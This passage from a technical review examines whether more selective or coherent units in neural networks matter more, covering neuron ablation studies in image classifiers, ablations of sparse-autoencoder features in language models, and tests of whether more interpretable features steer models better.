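In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the deletions on two other convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, and also recorded the accuracy on each class. For example, in an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, deleting a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

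These losses barely change the overall figure because it is an average over 365 equally large classes. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by 23/365, or 0.06 points. A few classes also improve slightly when a neuron is deleted, which offsets some of the loss.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that deleting more selective neurons in this network tended to reduce overall accuracy less. But the more selective a neuron was, the more its deletion reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. The two papers are compatible because Morcos and colleagues measured average importance, while Zhou and colleagues also measured something close to a targeted effect.

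The largest of 365 changes will be well above zero by chance alone, so the second result needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, deleted one coordinate and then reversed the rotation. This damaged the worst-hit class less than deleting a real neuron did.

They also tested whether a neuron's selectivity for each class could predict which class its deletion would harm most. A simple classifier, trained on neurons from three copies of the network and tested on two others, picked the right class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a uniform random guess. Because it was still wrong for most neurons, selectivity is only a rough guide to which class a deletion will harm most.

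### Changing selectivity during training

Deletion shows whether a finished network needs a particular neuron. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective neurons in the first place, because the other neurons learned their roles with that one present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, approached this second question by adding a term to the training loss:

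$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer, then over all layers except the output. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each value of $\alpha$.

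| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| Version of VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

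Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the weakest reward significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network could evade the penalty by spreading each selective signal over several neurons, so that no single neuron looks selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties made even these combinations less selective, so most of the selectivity was gone. But the highest selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks may still have relied on class-selective combinations close to the output.

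These experiments show that a network can classify images well with far less class selectivity than it would normally learn. But a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently from a normal one, so the experiments don't show that a normal network's selective neurons are unused. The harm from rewarding selectivity also doesn't show that naturally selective neurons are harmful. The reward applies to early layers too, where it may suppress general-purpose detectors, such as those for edges, that are needed to recognise every class.

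### Selectivity early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied why networks learn more selectivity than they seem to need. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

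They deleted neurons cumulatively at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers, deleting selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, though random deletions did more damage than selective ones at every stage. In the last group of layers, selective deletions always did more damage than random ones. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers, perhaps because they deleted neurons one at a time.

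Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle layers at a strength of $\alpha = -20$. Networks trained with the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate, but the penalty had little effect on accuracy if it began even one epoch later. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a trained network are mostly remnants of an early phase in which they were useful. They speculate that the network is close to linear at first, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut.

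The deletion results support this account better than the penalty results do. A penalty that strong could disrupt the first epoch whether or not selective neurons are useful. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also made the networks worse, as we would expect if any large disturbance at that stage is harmful.

### Selectivity combined with activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, deleted groups of neurons and took account of how active they were. For each class and layer, they did the following:

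1. Measure each neuron's selectivity for the class, defined here as its mean activation on that class minus its mean on other classes, along with its average activation on all images.
2. Divide the neurons into four equal bands by selectivity, and each band into four equal groups by average activation.
3. Delete one of the 16 groups and count how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of classes.

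They tested AlexNet on 50 classes, and VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 on eight. In all four networks, deleting the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. In AlexNet and VGG16, few of the other groups mattered much. The effect varied widely by class. Deleting the top group in one AlexNet layer moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, whereas no deletion moved "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60.

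This may explain why selectivity alone had looked like a weak predictor. Many selective neurons are barely active, so averaging over all of them dilutes the effect of the few that matter. However, setting a more active neuron to zero also changes the layer's activations more, which could account for some of the extra damage. The size of that change can't be the whole explanation in AlexNet and VGG16, because deleting equally active but less selective groups of neurons did much less damage. In MobileNetV2, highly active groups were important more generally, not only when they were selective. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) found that importance generally rises with activation, but that many highly active units still have little importance.

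Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise the class from each group's activations. Probes did well both on neurons that prefer the class and on neurons that respond to almost everything except that class. Deleting the second kind had no effect on how well the network recognised the class. The method makes this result likely, because deleting a neuron sets its activation to zero, and a neuron that is nearly off for bookcases is already close to zero on a bookcase image. Setting its activation to a high value instead might have had an effect.

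### Redundancy

Some selective neurons may also have seemed unimportant in these tests because other neurons carried the same information. A well-known example of this redundancy comes from a language model that Radford and colleagues trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest trained classifiers to detect sentiment from the model's neurons. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 91.8% with all the neurons, 91.9% without the sentiment neuron, and 88.5% with the sentiment neuron alone. A random set of 100 neurons usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

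The sentiment neuron is therefore both highly informative and dispensable. But Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, and that classifier could get the same information from other neurons. Their result shows that the information is redundant, but not how much the original language model relied on the neuron when it predicted text.

Deleting neurons in groups should reduce the problem, but studies that did this got conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues (2018) found little link between selectivity and importance when they deleted single neurons, but evidence that selectivity was beneficial when they deleted neurons cumulatively. Ranadive and colleagues also deleted neurons cumulatively, and found the reverse in all but the last layers. Zhou and colleagues built each group by repeatedly adding the neuron whose loss most reduced accuracy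 on a given class. Deleting five of these neurons lowered accuracy on the class by about 28%, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40%, while deleting random groups had a negligible effect. This shows that accuracy on a class can depend heavily on a small set of neurons, but it doesn't show that those neurons are the selective ones.

A later language-model experiment did not require choosing groups. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that intervening on a single readable unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this small effect to redundancy and recommends removing the direction that represents a property, which deletes every copy at once.

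### Broader measures of coherence

Class selectivity is a narrow proxy for coherence, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledged. They had not measured selectivity for features such as textures or shapes, and said it was unclear whether their results would apply to those features. Early evidence suggested that the results might not. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that deleting neurons selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than deleting less selective ones.

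Zhou and colleagues had also tried a broader measure, which compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions that people had labelled with 1,198 visual concepts. It divides the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover. This measure also predicted damage to the worst-hit class, but less strongly than class selectivity did. A concept such as "wheel" helps to identify many classes, so the damage from deleting its neuron is probably spread across them.

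More recent measures don't need labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate image model to compute how similar the images that activate a unit are, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, instead count how many other SAE features each pair of those images shares.

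Filus and Pokuciński come closest to repeating the 2018 tests with such measures. They trained 18 SAEs on the activations of each of three vision models, and then a classifier on each SAE's features. For each class, they deleted the features to which the classifier gave the most weight. Classifiers lost more accuracy on the class when their SAEs had higher average coherence. When one feature was deleted, the correlation between average coherence and accuracy loss was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2.

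However, these correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more coherent features within one SAE matter more. The SAEs also allowed different numbers of active features per image, from 10 to 64. If an SAE describes an image with only 10 features, each carries more of the information, so deleting one should do more damage. Sparsity could explain much of the correlation, because the sparsest SAEs often had the highest coherence too. Because the deletions affected a classifier trained on the SAE's features, they also don't show what the vision model itself uses.

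Other recent studies test selected units inside a model, with mixed results:

- In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that deleting 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected classification, while deleting random neurons did not.
- In an aircraft classifier, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected SAE features one at a time. This lowered the correct class's logit by an average of 0.098, compared with almost nothing for random features. A fall of that size lowers a probability by at most about 2.5 percentage points if the other logits stay the same.
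- In the deeper half of a vision transformer, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that ablating features learned from activations hurt other classes more than the target class.
- *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examined neurons selective for speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring 36 of these neurons did not improve the model's reconstruction of images.

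None of these studies ranks all the neurons or features of one vision model by a broad coherence score and compares that ranking with the damage from deleting each one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more coherent neurons to matter more. It models a network that has too few neurons to give every property its own. If the network divides its capacity to minimise the loss, the most important properties get the cleanest neurons and the rest stay in superposition. The model predicts that as networks grow, neurons that recur across independently trained networks become more coherent and the others do not. The prediction held when GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top 20 images shared a single visual property. Dravid and colleagues did not delete the neurons, though, so whether the more coherent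 ones matter more to the network's output is still untested.

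## Removing coherent and incoherent sparse-autoencoder features

Studies of SAE features in language models label some features as coherent, ablate them, and measure how the output changes. Two of these studies also ablate other features from the same SAE. That comparison is essential because the damage from removing a coherent feature is little evidence that coherence predicts importance unless removing an incoherent one does less damage.

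### Features that promote related tokens

Liu and Deng label a feature as coherent if it passes all three of their criteria: the tokens it promotes have similar spellings, those tokens have similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated. A typical example is a feature that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https". The threshold for each criterion is the median value at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B are coherent.

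To check the labels, Liu and Deng showed another language model each feature's five most promoted tokens and asked whether they expressed a single meaning. Its answers agreed with the labels about 92% of the time, but the check covered only features that met all three criteria or none.

The ablation test compares features in pairs:

1. Choose 100 coherent features at one layer.
2. For each one, take the text that activates it most in Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks.
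3. Find a second feature in the same layer that fails all three criteria, is active at the same token, and has a decoder vector of nearly the same length (within 5%).
4. Set each feature to zero in turn and record how the prediction of the next token changes.

Liu and Deng ran this test at eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama 3.1 8B, and found matches for 51 to 99 features per layer. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the coherent feature had more effect on the logit of that feature's most promoted token. The median change in that logit ranged across layers from 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for incoherent ones. The median KL divergence over the whole vocabulary was 0.016–0.38 for coherent features and 0.0001–0.005 for incoherent ones.

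These are very large differences, but the incoherent features may have been much less active. An ablation removes the decoder vector multiplied by the feature's activation, and Liu and Deng matched features only on the length of their decoder vectors. They ablated each coherent feature at its highest recorded activation, while an incoherent feature only had to be active. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, mention that the Gemma SAEs have decoder vectors of length 1, which would mean that matching on length has no effect in Gemma.

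For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the length of the removed vector, so removing a vector ten times as long gives about a hundred times the divergence. At layer 20 of Gemma, the median divergence was 0.0230 for coherent features and 0.0002 for incoherent ones. Coherent features that were about 11 times as active would produce this gap even if the model were equally sensitive to both directions. Across the 16 layers, the activation ratio needed to produce the gap ranges from roughly 4 to 28. Without the activations, we can't tell how much of the gap would remain after controlling for their size.

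The logit readout gives the coherent feature a further advantage, because it tracks the token which that feature promotes most.

The label also partly selects for the effect that the test measures. Suppose a feature raises one token's logit by 1 more than it raises those of 99 others. A softmax over the 100 tokens gives the top token a share of only 2.7%, so the effect counts as spread out. If the lead is 10, the share is 99.6%. Requiring a concentrated effect therefore favours features that raise some token's logit a lot. This didn't guarantee the result, because the label is based only on the direct path from the feature to the output, while the ablation runs through every remaining layer. At layer 5 of Gemma, with 36 layers remaining, removing a coherent feature typically changed its token's logit by 1.4.

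Each coherent feature is also removed in only one text, the one that activates it most. That text may not be representative of other texts, since *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same features in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the logits.

This test measured output coherence, so the result may not carry over to features that people have described from their inputs. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared input-based and output-based descriptions of features that had reliable descriptions of both kinds, and found that the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features.

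A fairer test would also run each pair on the text that most activates the incoherent feature, remove vectors of equal length, and compare only the KL divergences.

### Coherent features and attention

The same paper has a result about attention layers that points the other way. For each token, every attention head computes a query vector and a key vector. The head copies more information to a token from the earlier tokens whose keys have higher dot products with that token's query.

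Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads to score how much attention one feature in every pair would draw to the other. They added up each feature's ten highest scores in each head. In both Gemma models, incoherent features had higher average totals than coherent ones at most layers, and more of them were in the highest-scoring quarter of all features. The two groups' totals overlapped considerably.

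In Llama, the result was the same from layer 11 onwards. Hardly any features in the earlier layers promote a coherent group of tokens, so Liu and Deng labelled those features as coherent or incoherent based on the tokens they respond to. With these labels, coherent features could have higher attention scores than incoherent ones. Liu and Deng suggest that recognising the incoming tokens and passing the information on requires a lot of attention early in the network.

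These scores come from the weights alone, so they show how a feature could affect attention, not how it does on real text. Two features with a high joint score might never be active in the same passage. Liu and Deng then ablated features with a specialised role in attention, using the same kind of paired comparison. Removing a feature with a sharply focused query changed the head's attention pattern by a median KL divergence of 0.010–0.246, compared with 0.00004–0.0017 for the matched features. The specialised feature had the larger effect in 93–100% of pairs.

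The paired design favours token features when the readout is a token and attention features when it is attention. It is a good way to confirm that a feature has the particular effect its weights predict, but it can't show which kind of feature matters more to the model overall.

The token test may also miss some of what incoherent features do. Each text ends where the coherent feature peaks, so no later tokens can attend back to that position, and the test misses any effect through keys. For this reason, Liu and Deng kept the full text when they tested features that act through keys.

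### Features for a single token

Cho and colleagues study the narrowest kind of coherent feature, one that stands for a single word, such as "Manhattan" in its various capitalisations. For their ablations, they identified these features by checking whether the decoder vector points much more closely towards one token's embedding (the vector with which the model first represents that token) than towards any other. The gap between the best and second-best match had to be in the top 1% for the layer.

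The researchers removed each single-token feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of text and averaged the change in its token's logit. They compared this with the effect of removing random features from the same SAE whose average activation when active was within a factor of two of the original feature's. This controls for size better than matching decoder vectors alone. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the controls did.

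But the typical effect was small. In six of the seven combinations, the median fall in the logit was between 0.002 and 0.027. A fall of 0.027 lowers a probability by at most 0.7 percentage points if the other logits stay the same. In the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, the median fall was 0.37, which could lower a probability by up to 9 points.

These features also varied widely in importance, although all of them are about as coherent as a feature can be. Removing a number feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.52, compared with 0.22 for function words (such as "the") and 0.06 for ordinary nouns. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. A feature with a very clear description may therefore have little effect, even on the word it describes.

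#### What the controls were

Cho and colleagues ablated control features too, but their controls are features that don't stand for a single token, which would include coherent ones such as a feature for Arabic script or for legal language. The readout also favours the single-token features, since it is always the logit of their own token. Ablating the controls barely changed that logit, with a median change of 0.0012 or less in every combination. If many of the controls were inactive at the tokens where the single-token feature was active, removing them there could not have had any effect. Matching features on how strongly they activate when active doesn't rule this out.

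Another comparison in the paper is more informative. A feature that points towards a token's embedding might affect that token whether or not it is a single-token feature, so Cho and colleagues compared single-token features with the other features that pointed most closely towards the same embedding. Removing the single-token features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine tests, but the gap was sometimes much smaller. At layer 1 of Llama, removing them lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, compared with 1.32 for the closest alternatives, so more than two-thirds of the effect there didn't require a single-token feature. The alternatives were still much less closely aligned with the embedding, and equally well-aligned ones might have narrowed the gap further.

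#### Early and late layers

In Gemma 2 2B, removing a single-token feature from the last quarter of the layers lowered its token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one from the first quarter, depending on the SAE. To see what early features do, Cho and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each later layer. Removing early features changed these intermediate logits far more than removing late ones did, partly because more layers follow an early feature. Measuring only the final logit would make early features look unimportant.

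Llama is an exception to this pattern. The damage to the final logit was greatest at layer 1 (1.83) and fell to 0.11 by layer 30. Any comparison between coherent and incoherent features therefore has to account for depth, though its effect varies by model.

#### Does the token recover?

Cho and colleagues also report that single-token features in the Llama Scope family of SAEs are redundant. When a feature was ablated, its token's rank among all tokens at most doubled for 96–98% of the features, compared with 62–71% for the Gemma Scope family in two Gemma 2 models. They describe this as recovery, in which other features compensate for the missing one.

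But the recovery rate is based on the token's logit-lens rank at the layer where the feature was removed, before any later layer has processed the change. A high rate means that the ablation didn't move the token far down the ranking at that layer. This can happen even when the effect is substantial, because a token that leads by 5 logits can lose 1 and still be first. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the highest recovery rates but also by far the largest median fall in the final logit, so its features do matter to its output.

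The evidence that importance depends on the SAE is stronger. Cho and colleagues compared four SAEs that each let a fixed number of features, $k$, be active at a time. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and the same kind of feature each time. The average fall in the logit was 0.152 with $k=25$, 0.094 with $k=50$, 0.060 with $k=75$ and 0.036 with $k=100$. When fewer features can be active, each one probably carries more of the activation, which makes it look more important. SAEs that don't fix the number of active features showed no such trend.

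### Ten selective features in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a negative relationship between coherence and importance. It uses GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Munigety trained a small SAE on the model's activations at the last token of these prompts and looked for features that are much more active when a particular name is the answer than when it is the repeated name. A feature's selectivity is the ratio between its average activations in these two cases.

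Munigety then removed each of the ten leading features and measured the change in the logit difference between the two names on prompts where the feature's name was the answer. Removing more selective features tended to lower this difference less, with a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and the size of the fall. The three most selective features, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had selectivity ratios of 322, 165 and 80, and removing them lowered the difference by 0.34, 0.30 and 0.52. The features for Jane, Tom and Mary had ratios between 9 and 19, and removing each one lowered it by about 1.

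Ten features are too few to establish this. The correlation of −0.56 has a p-value of about 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.88 to +0.10. Its negative sign also depends entirely on the three extreme ratios, since the correlation among the other seven features is about +0.49, which isn't significant either.

The ratio is an unstable measure because its denominator, the feature's activation when the name is not the answer, is close to zero for the most selective features. A feature that averages 40 when the name is the answer and 0.25 when it is not has a ratio of 160. If the lower figure were 0.125, the ratio would double to 320, although the feature would be no easier to describe.

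The measured effects also differ between experiments. In a later experiment in the same paper, removing the Sid feature on ordinary prompts lowered the logit difference by 0.85, compared with 0.34 in the earlier one. The effect rose from 0.52 to 0.78 for Adam and fell from 0.97 to 0.92 for Mary. Substituting the three later values reduces the correlation to about −0.07.

All ten features were also highly selective, so even a reliable correlation among them would be weak evidence of how they compare with the hundreds of features in the same SAE that have no clear link to a name. Guo and colleagues have a more solid result on the choice of features. They found that sets of features chosen by estimated effect had a larger effect when ablated on new prompts than sets chosen by how well their activations correlated with the behaviour. Selecting by correlation can therefore miss important features,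 but this doesn't mean that selective features are usually unimportant.

Munigety also removed the 15 most selective features together, and the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. This is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant ways of doing the task. Each prompt has only one right answer and each feature responds mainly to one name, so most of the 15 were probably contributing little on any given prompt.

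The study's most useful experiment changed the wording of the prompts to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to". The ten features were almost as active as before when their name was the answer, so their descriptions still fitted. But the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, so a feature can be equally coherent in two settings and about half as important in one of them.

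### Models with known properties

Researchers have to infer what a feature represents in a real language model. Some have avoided this by building artificial tasks in which they know every relevant property in advance.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a small network that must compress 32 properties into 8 dimensions. After training, the network represented 22 of them and dropped the 10 least important. The study then trained SAEs on the network's activations and matched each property to the feature whose decoder vector was closest to it in direction, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a successful match. It measures a feature's importance by how much removing the feature affects the target property, relative to the side effects on other properties.

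In the first experiment, removing features that matched a property more closely had more specific effects, with a correlation of 0.657 across a good SAE and a deliberately weakened one. But in the weakened SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their property was present on its own, so removing them had no effect.

Only one of these 17 features passed the 0.90 threshold, with a similarity of 0.92, although the paper's abstract describes all 17 as 77% of the features that passed. The other 16 were poor matches, so their lack of effect is unsurprising and supports a link between the quality of a match and the feature's importance.

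The study later retrained and retested both SAEs under stricter computational settings, and the weakened SAE's results changed a great deal. This time 18 of its 22 features passed the threshold, though three of the 18 were never active for their property. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and two were never active for their property. Among the active features, the correlation between similarity and specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the weakened one.

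All five inactive features in the second test were inactive for the same reason. The network had stored some pairs of properties as opposite directions along a single line, which saves space. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so a feature pointing along that line responds to only one of the two properties. Each of the five features was active and important for one property, but the matching procedure also wrongly labelled it with the other because it ignored the sign of the similarity.

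This kind of error can occur in any study that labels features from their weights, including those by Liu and Deng and by Cho and colleagues. It is easy to detect by checking that the feature is active when it should be. Cho and colleagues checked 2,872 single-token features in Llama, and every one was active on its token at least once.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also applies its test to a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven of 83 concepts had a matching feature, even with the threshold lowered to 0.50, and one of the seven features was never active for its concept. The true share of matching features that are never active for their concept could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

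In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) give clearer examples of coherent features that seem to do nothing. They trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One language consists of arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes first, so a model has to track how many more expressions it needs to finish a sequence. An SAE trained on the model's first layer had a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

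If the model used this feature to count, changing it should make the model stop too early or too late. Menon and colleagues fixed the feature at zero, at its highest value and at the negative of that value. In each of the four examples they give, the model still produced the right number of expressions. They also tested a feature that was active only on adjectives, in a model trained on simple English sentences. Fixing it at a range of values had no visible effect on the proportions of adjectives and other parts of speech, or on how often the model's sentences were grammatical.

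These features have a very clear relationship with their inputs. However, Menon and colleagues measured effects in the generated text, which can stay the same even when the token probabilities change. Redundant features may also have hidden an effect, and there were no incoherent features for comparison. The examples show that a feature can have a precise description without being important, but not how common such features are or whether incoherent ones have more effect.

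### How the designs compare

The best-supported finding is that features whose decoder vectors point towards particular tokens affect those tokens more than other features do, which links output coherence to a targeted effect. None of these studies ablates features across the full range of coherence while removing vectors of equal length and using a readout that favours neither coherent nor incoherent features. None measures average importance over ordinary text either, so they don't show how much of a model's overall performance depends on its coherent features.

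| Study | Features tested | Control | Readout | Relation between coherence and importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Deng, token test | Features that promote related tokens | Incoherent features with similar decoder length, but not matched on activation | Logit of the coherent feature's top token, and KL divergence | Positive |
| Liu and Deng, attention scores | All features in a layer, with no ablation | Coherent features compared with incoherent ones | Query and key scores in the next layer | Mostly negative, but sometimes positive in early Llama layers |
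| Cho and colleagues | Features for a single token | Other features with similar activation, some of them probably coherent | Logit of the single-token feature's own token | Positive |
| Munigety | Ten highly selective features for names | No incoherent features | Logit difference on prompts where the name is the answer | Negative, but not significant |
| *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* | Features matched to known properties | Close matches compared with weaker ones | Effect on the property relative to effects on others | Positive, with exceptions due mainly to wrong labels |
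| Menon and colleagues | Features for a counter and for parts of speech | No incoherent features | Generated text | No visible effect of coherent features |

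## Whether better-explained features steer a model better

The ablation studies mostly tested narrow kinds of coherent feature, such as features for a single word. Steering studies cover a wider range because they test whether amplifying a feature moves the output towards whatever its written description names.

### How to score steering

The usual method adds the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

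$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steer}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m_f\, \mathbf{d}_f$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $m_f$ is a natural scale for it, such as its highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. If the feature's highest activation is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the method adds $10\,\mathbf{d}_f$. A small $\alpha$ may not change the model's output, and a large one can make the model repeat a single word.

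Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a widely used test. The steered model answers everyday instructions, and a second language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Suppose the feature's description is "baseball" and the instruction asks for a poem about the sea. A fluent poem about the sea with a clumsy mention of baseball gets 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings, for a score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5. If the model writes only "baseball baseball baseball", it gets 2 for the concept but 0 for the other two, and a zero on any rating makes the score 0. Wu and colleagues choose the steering factor on half of the instructions and report the score on the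 other half.

SAE features steered poorly, with an average score of 0.165 in two Gemma 2 models, compared with 0.894 for telling the model to include the concept. Wu and colleagues then tried to find a better feature for each concept by choosing the one whose activation best separated texts about the concept from other texts. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

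The concept in this test comes from the feature's description, which covers only the text that activates the feature. A feature with a large effect on the output can therefore score 0 because its description names the wrong concept. A wrong description also tends to lower the feature's interpretability score, so the test is biased towards finding a positive link between the two scores.

### Comparing whole dictionaries

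The largest comparison of interpretability and steering is *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, which Wang, Hu and colleagues released in 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026. They trained 90 SAEs, using five architectures at six levels of sparsity in each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on the residual stream at one middle layer. They scored a feature's interpretability by how accurately a judge predicted which of 14 new excerpts activate it. For each SAE, they averaged this score over 100 random features, then averaged the AxBench scores for steering with those features.

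They compared the two averages using Kendall's tau, which is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it doesn't. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Active features per token (approximate) | Kendall's tau | p-value |
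|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so the individual figures are rough. They average 0.165, with an interval that includes zero (−0.029 to 0.359). Some of the overall link may therefore come from sparsity, if sparser SAEs have features that are both easier to describe and better at steering. The SAEs within each row also come from three models and five architectures, so they differ in more than interpretability.

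The main limitation is that these correlations compare whole dictionaries, and a link between averages needn't hold for individual features. Imagine two dictionaries with two features each:

| Dictionary | Feature | Interpretability | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Dictionary A has the higher average on both measures, but within each dictionary the less interpretable feature steers better. A researcher could use the averages to choose between SAEs, but would need the within-dictionary comparison to choose a feature from one of them. Wang and colleagues' result is evidence only about choosing between SAEs.

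### Whether the link disappears among the best steering features

Many features have little effect when amplified, so Wang and colleagues looked for a quick way to find the ones that do. They gave the model the words "From my experience," amplified one feature, and measured the change in token confidence, which in their setting is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\text{after}} + \log p_{\text{before}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of whichever token is then the most likely. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is −1.39. They selected features with large changes in either direction, since both show that the feature affects the prediction.

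Steering scores more than doubled, from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. Some of this gain may be luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several sets of features for each SAE, some with five features or fewer, and kept the set that steered best.

They also report a 52.52% improvement over the best earlier selection method, the output score of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (described below). The improvements calculated from the three models' scores are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the new method raised scores by an average of about 128% over no selection and the old one raised them by about 75%.

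After selection, Wang and colleagues found a tau of −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067, and concluded that the link between interpretability and steering had vanished. But this tau compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not with its steering score after selection. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100%, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. Wang and colleagues therefore found that more interpretable SAEs don't gain a larger percentage from selection, and the original link could still hold.

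Selecting features by their effect can also shrink a correlation by itself, because it leaves less variation to explain. If interpretability and steering were normally distributed across features with a correlation of 0.45, the correlation among the tenth of features that steer best would be only about 0.20, even though the underlying relationship was unchanged. The two measures also describe different sets of features, since the interpretability score still reflects the SAE's average feature while the gain depends on the few selected ones. A better test would score the selected features individually on both measures and correct for the narrower range.

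### Features that detect and features that promote

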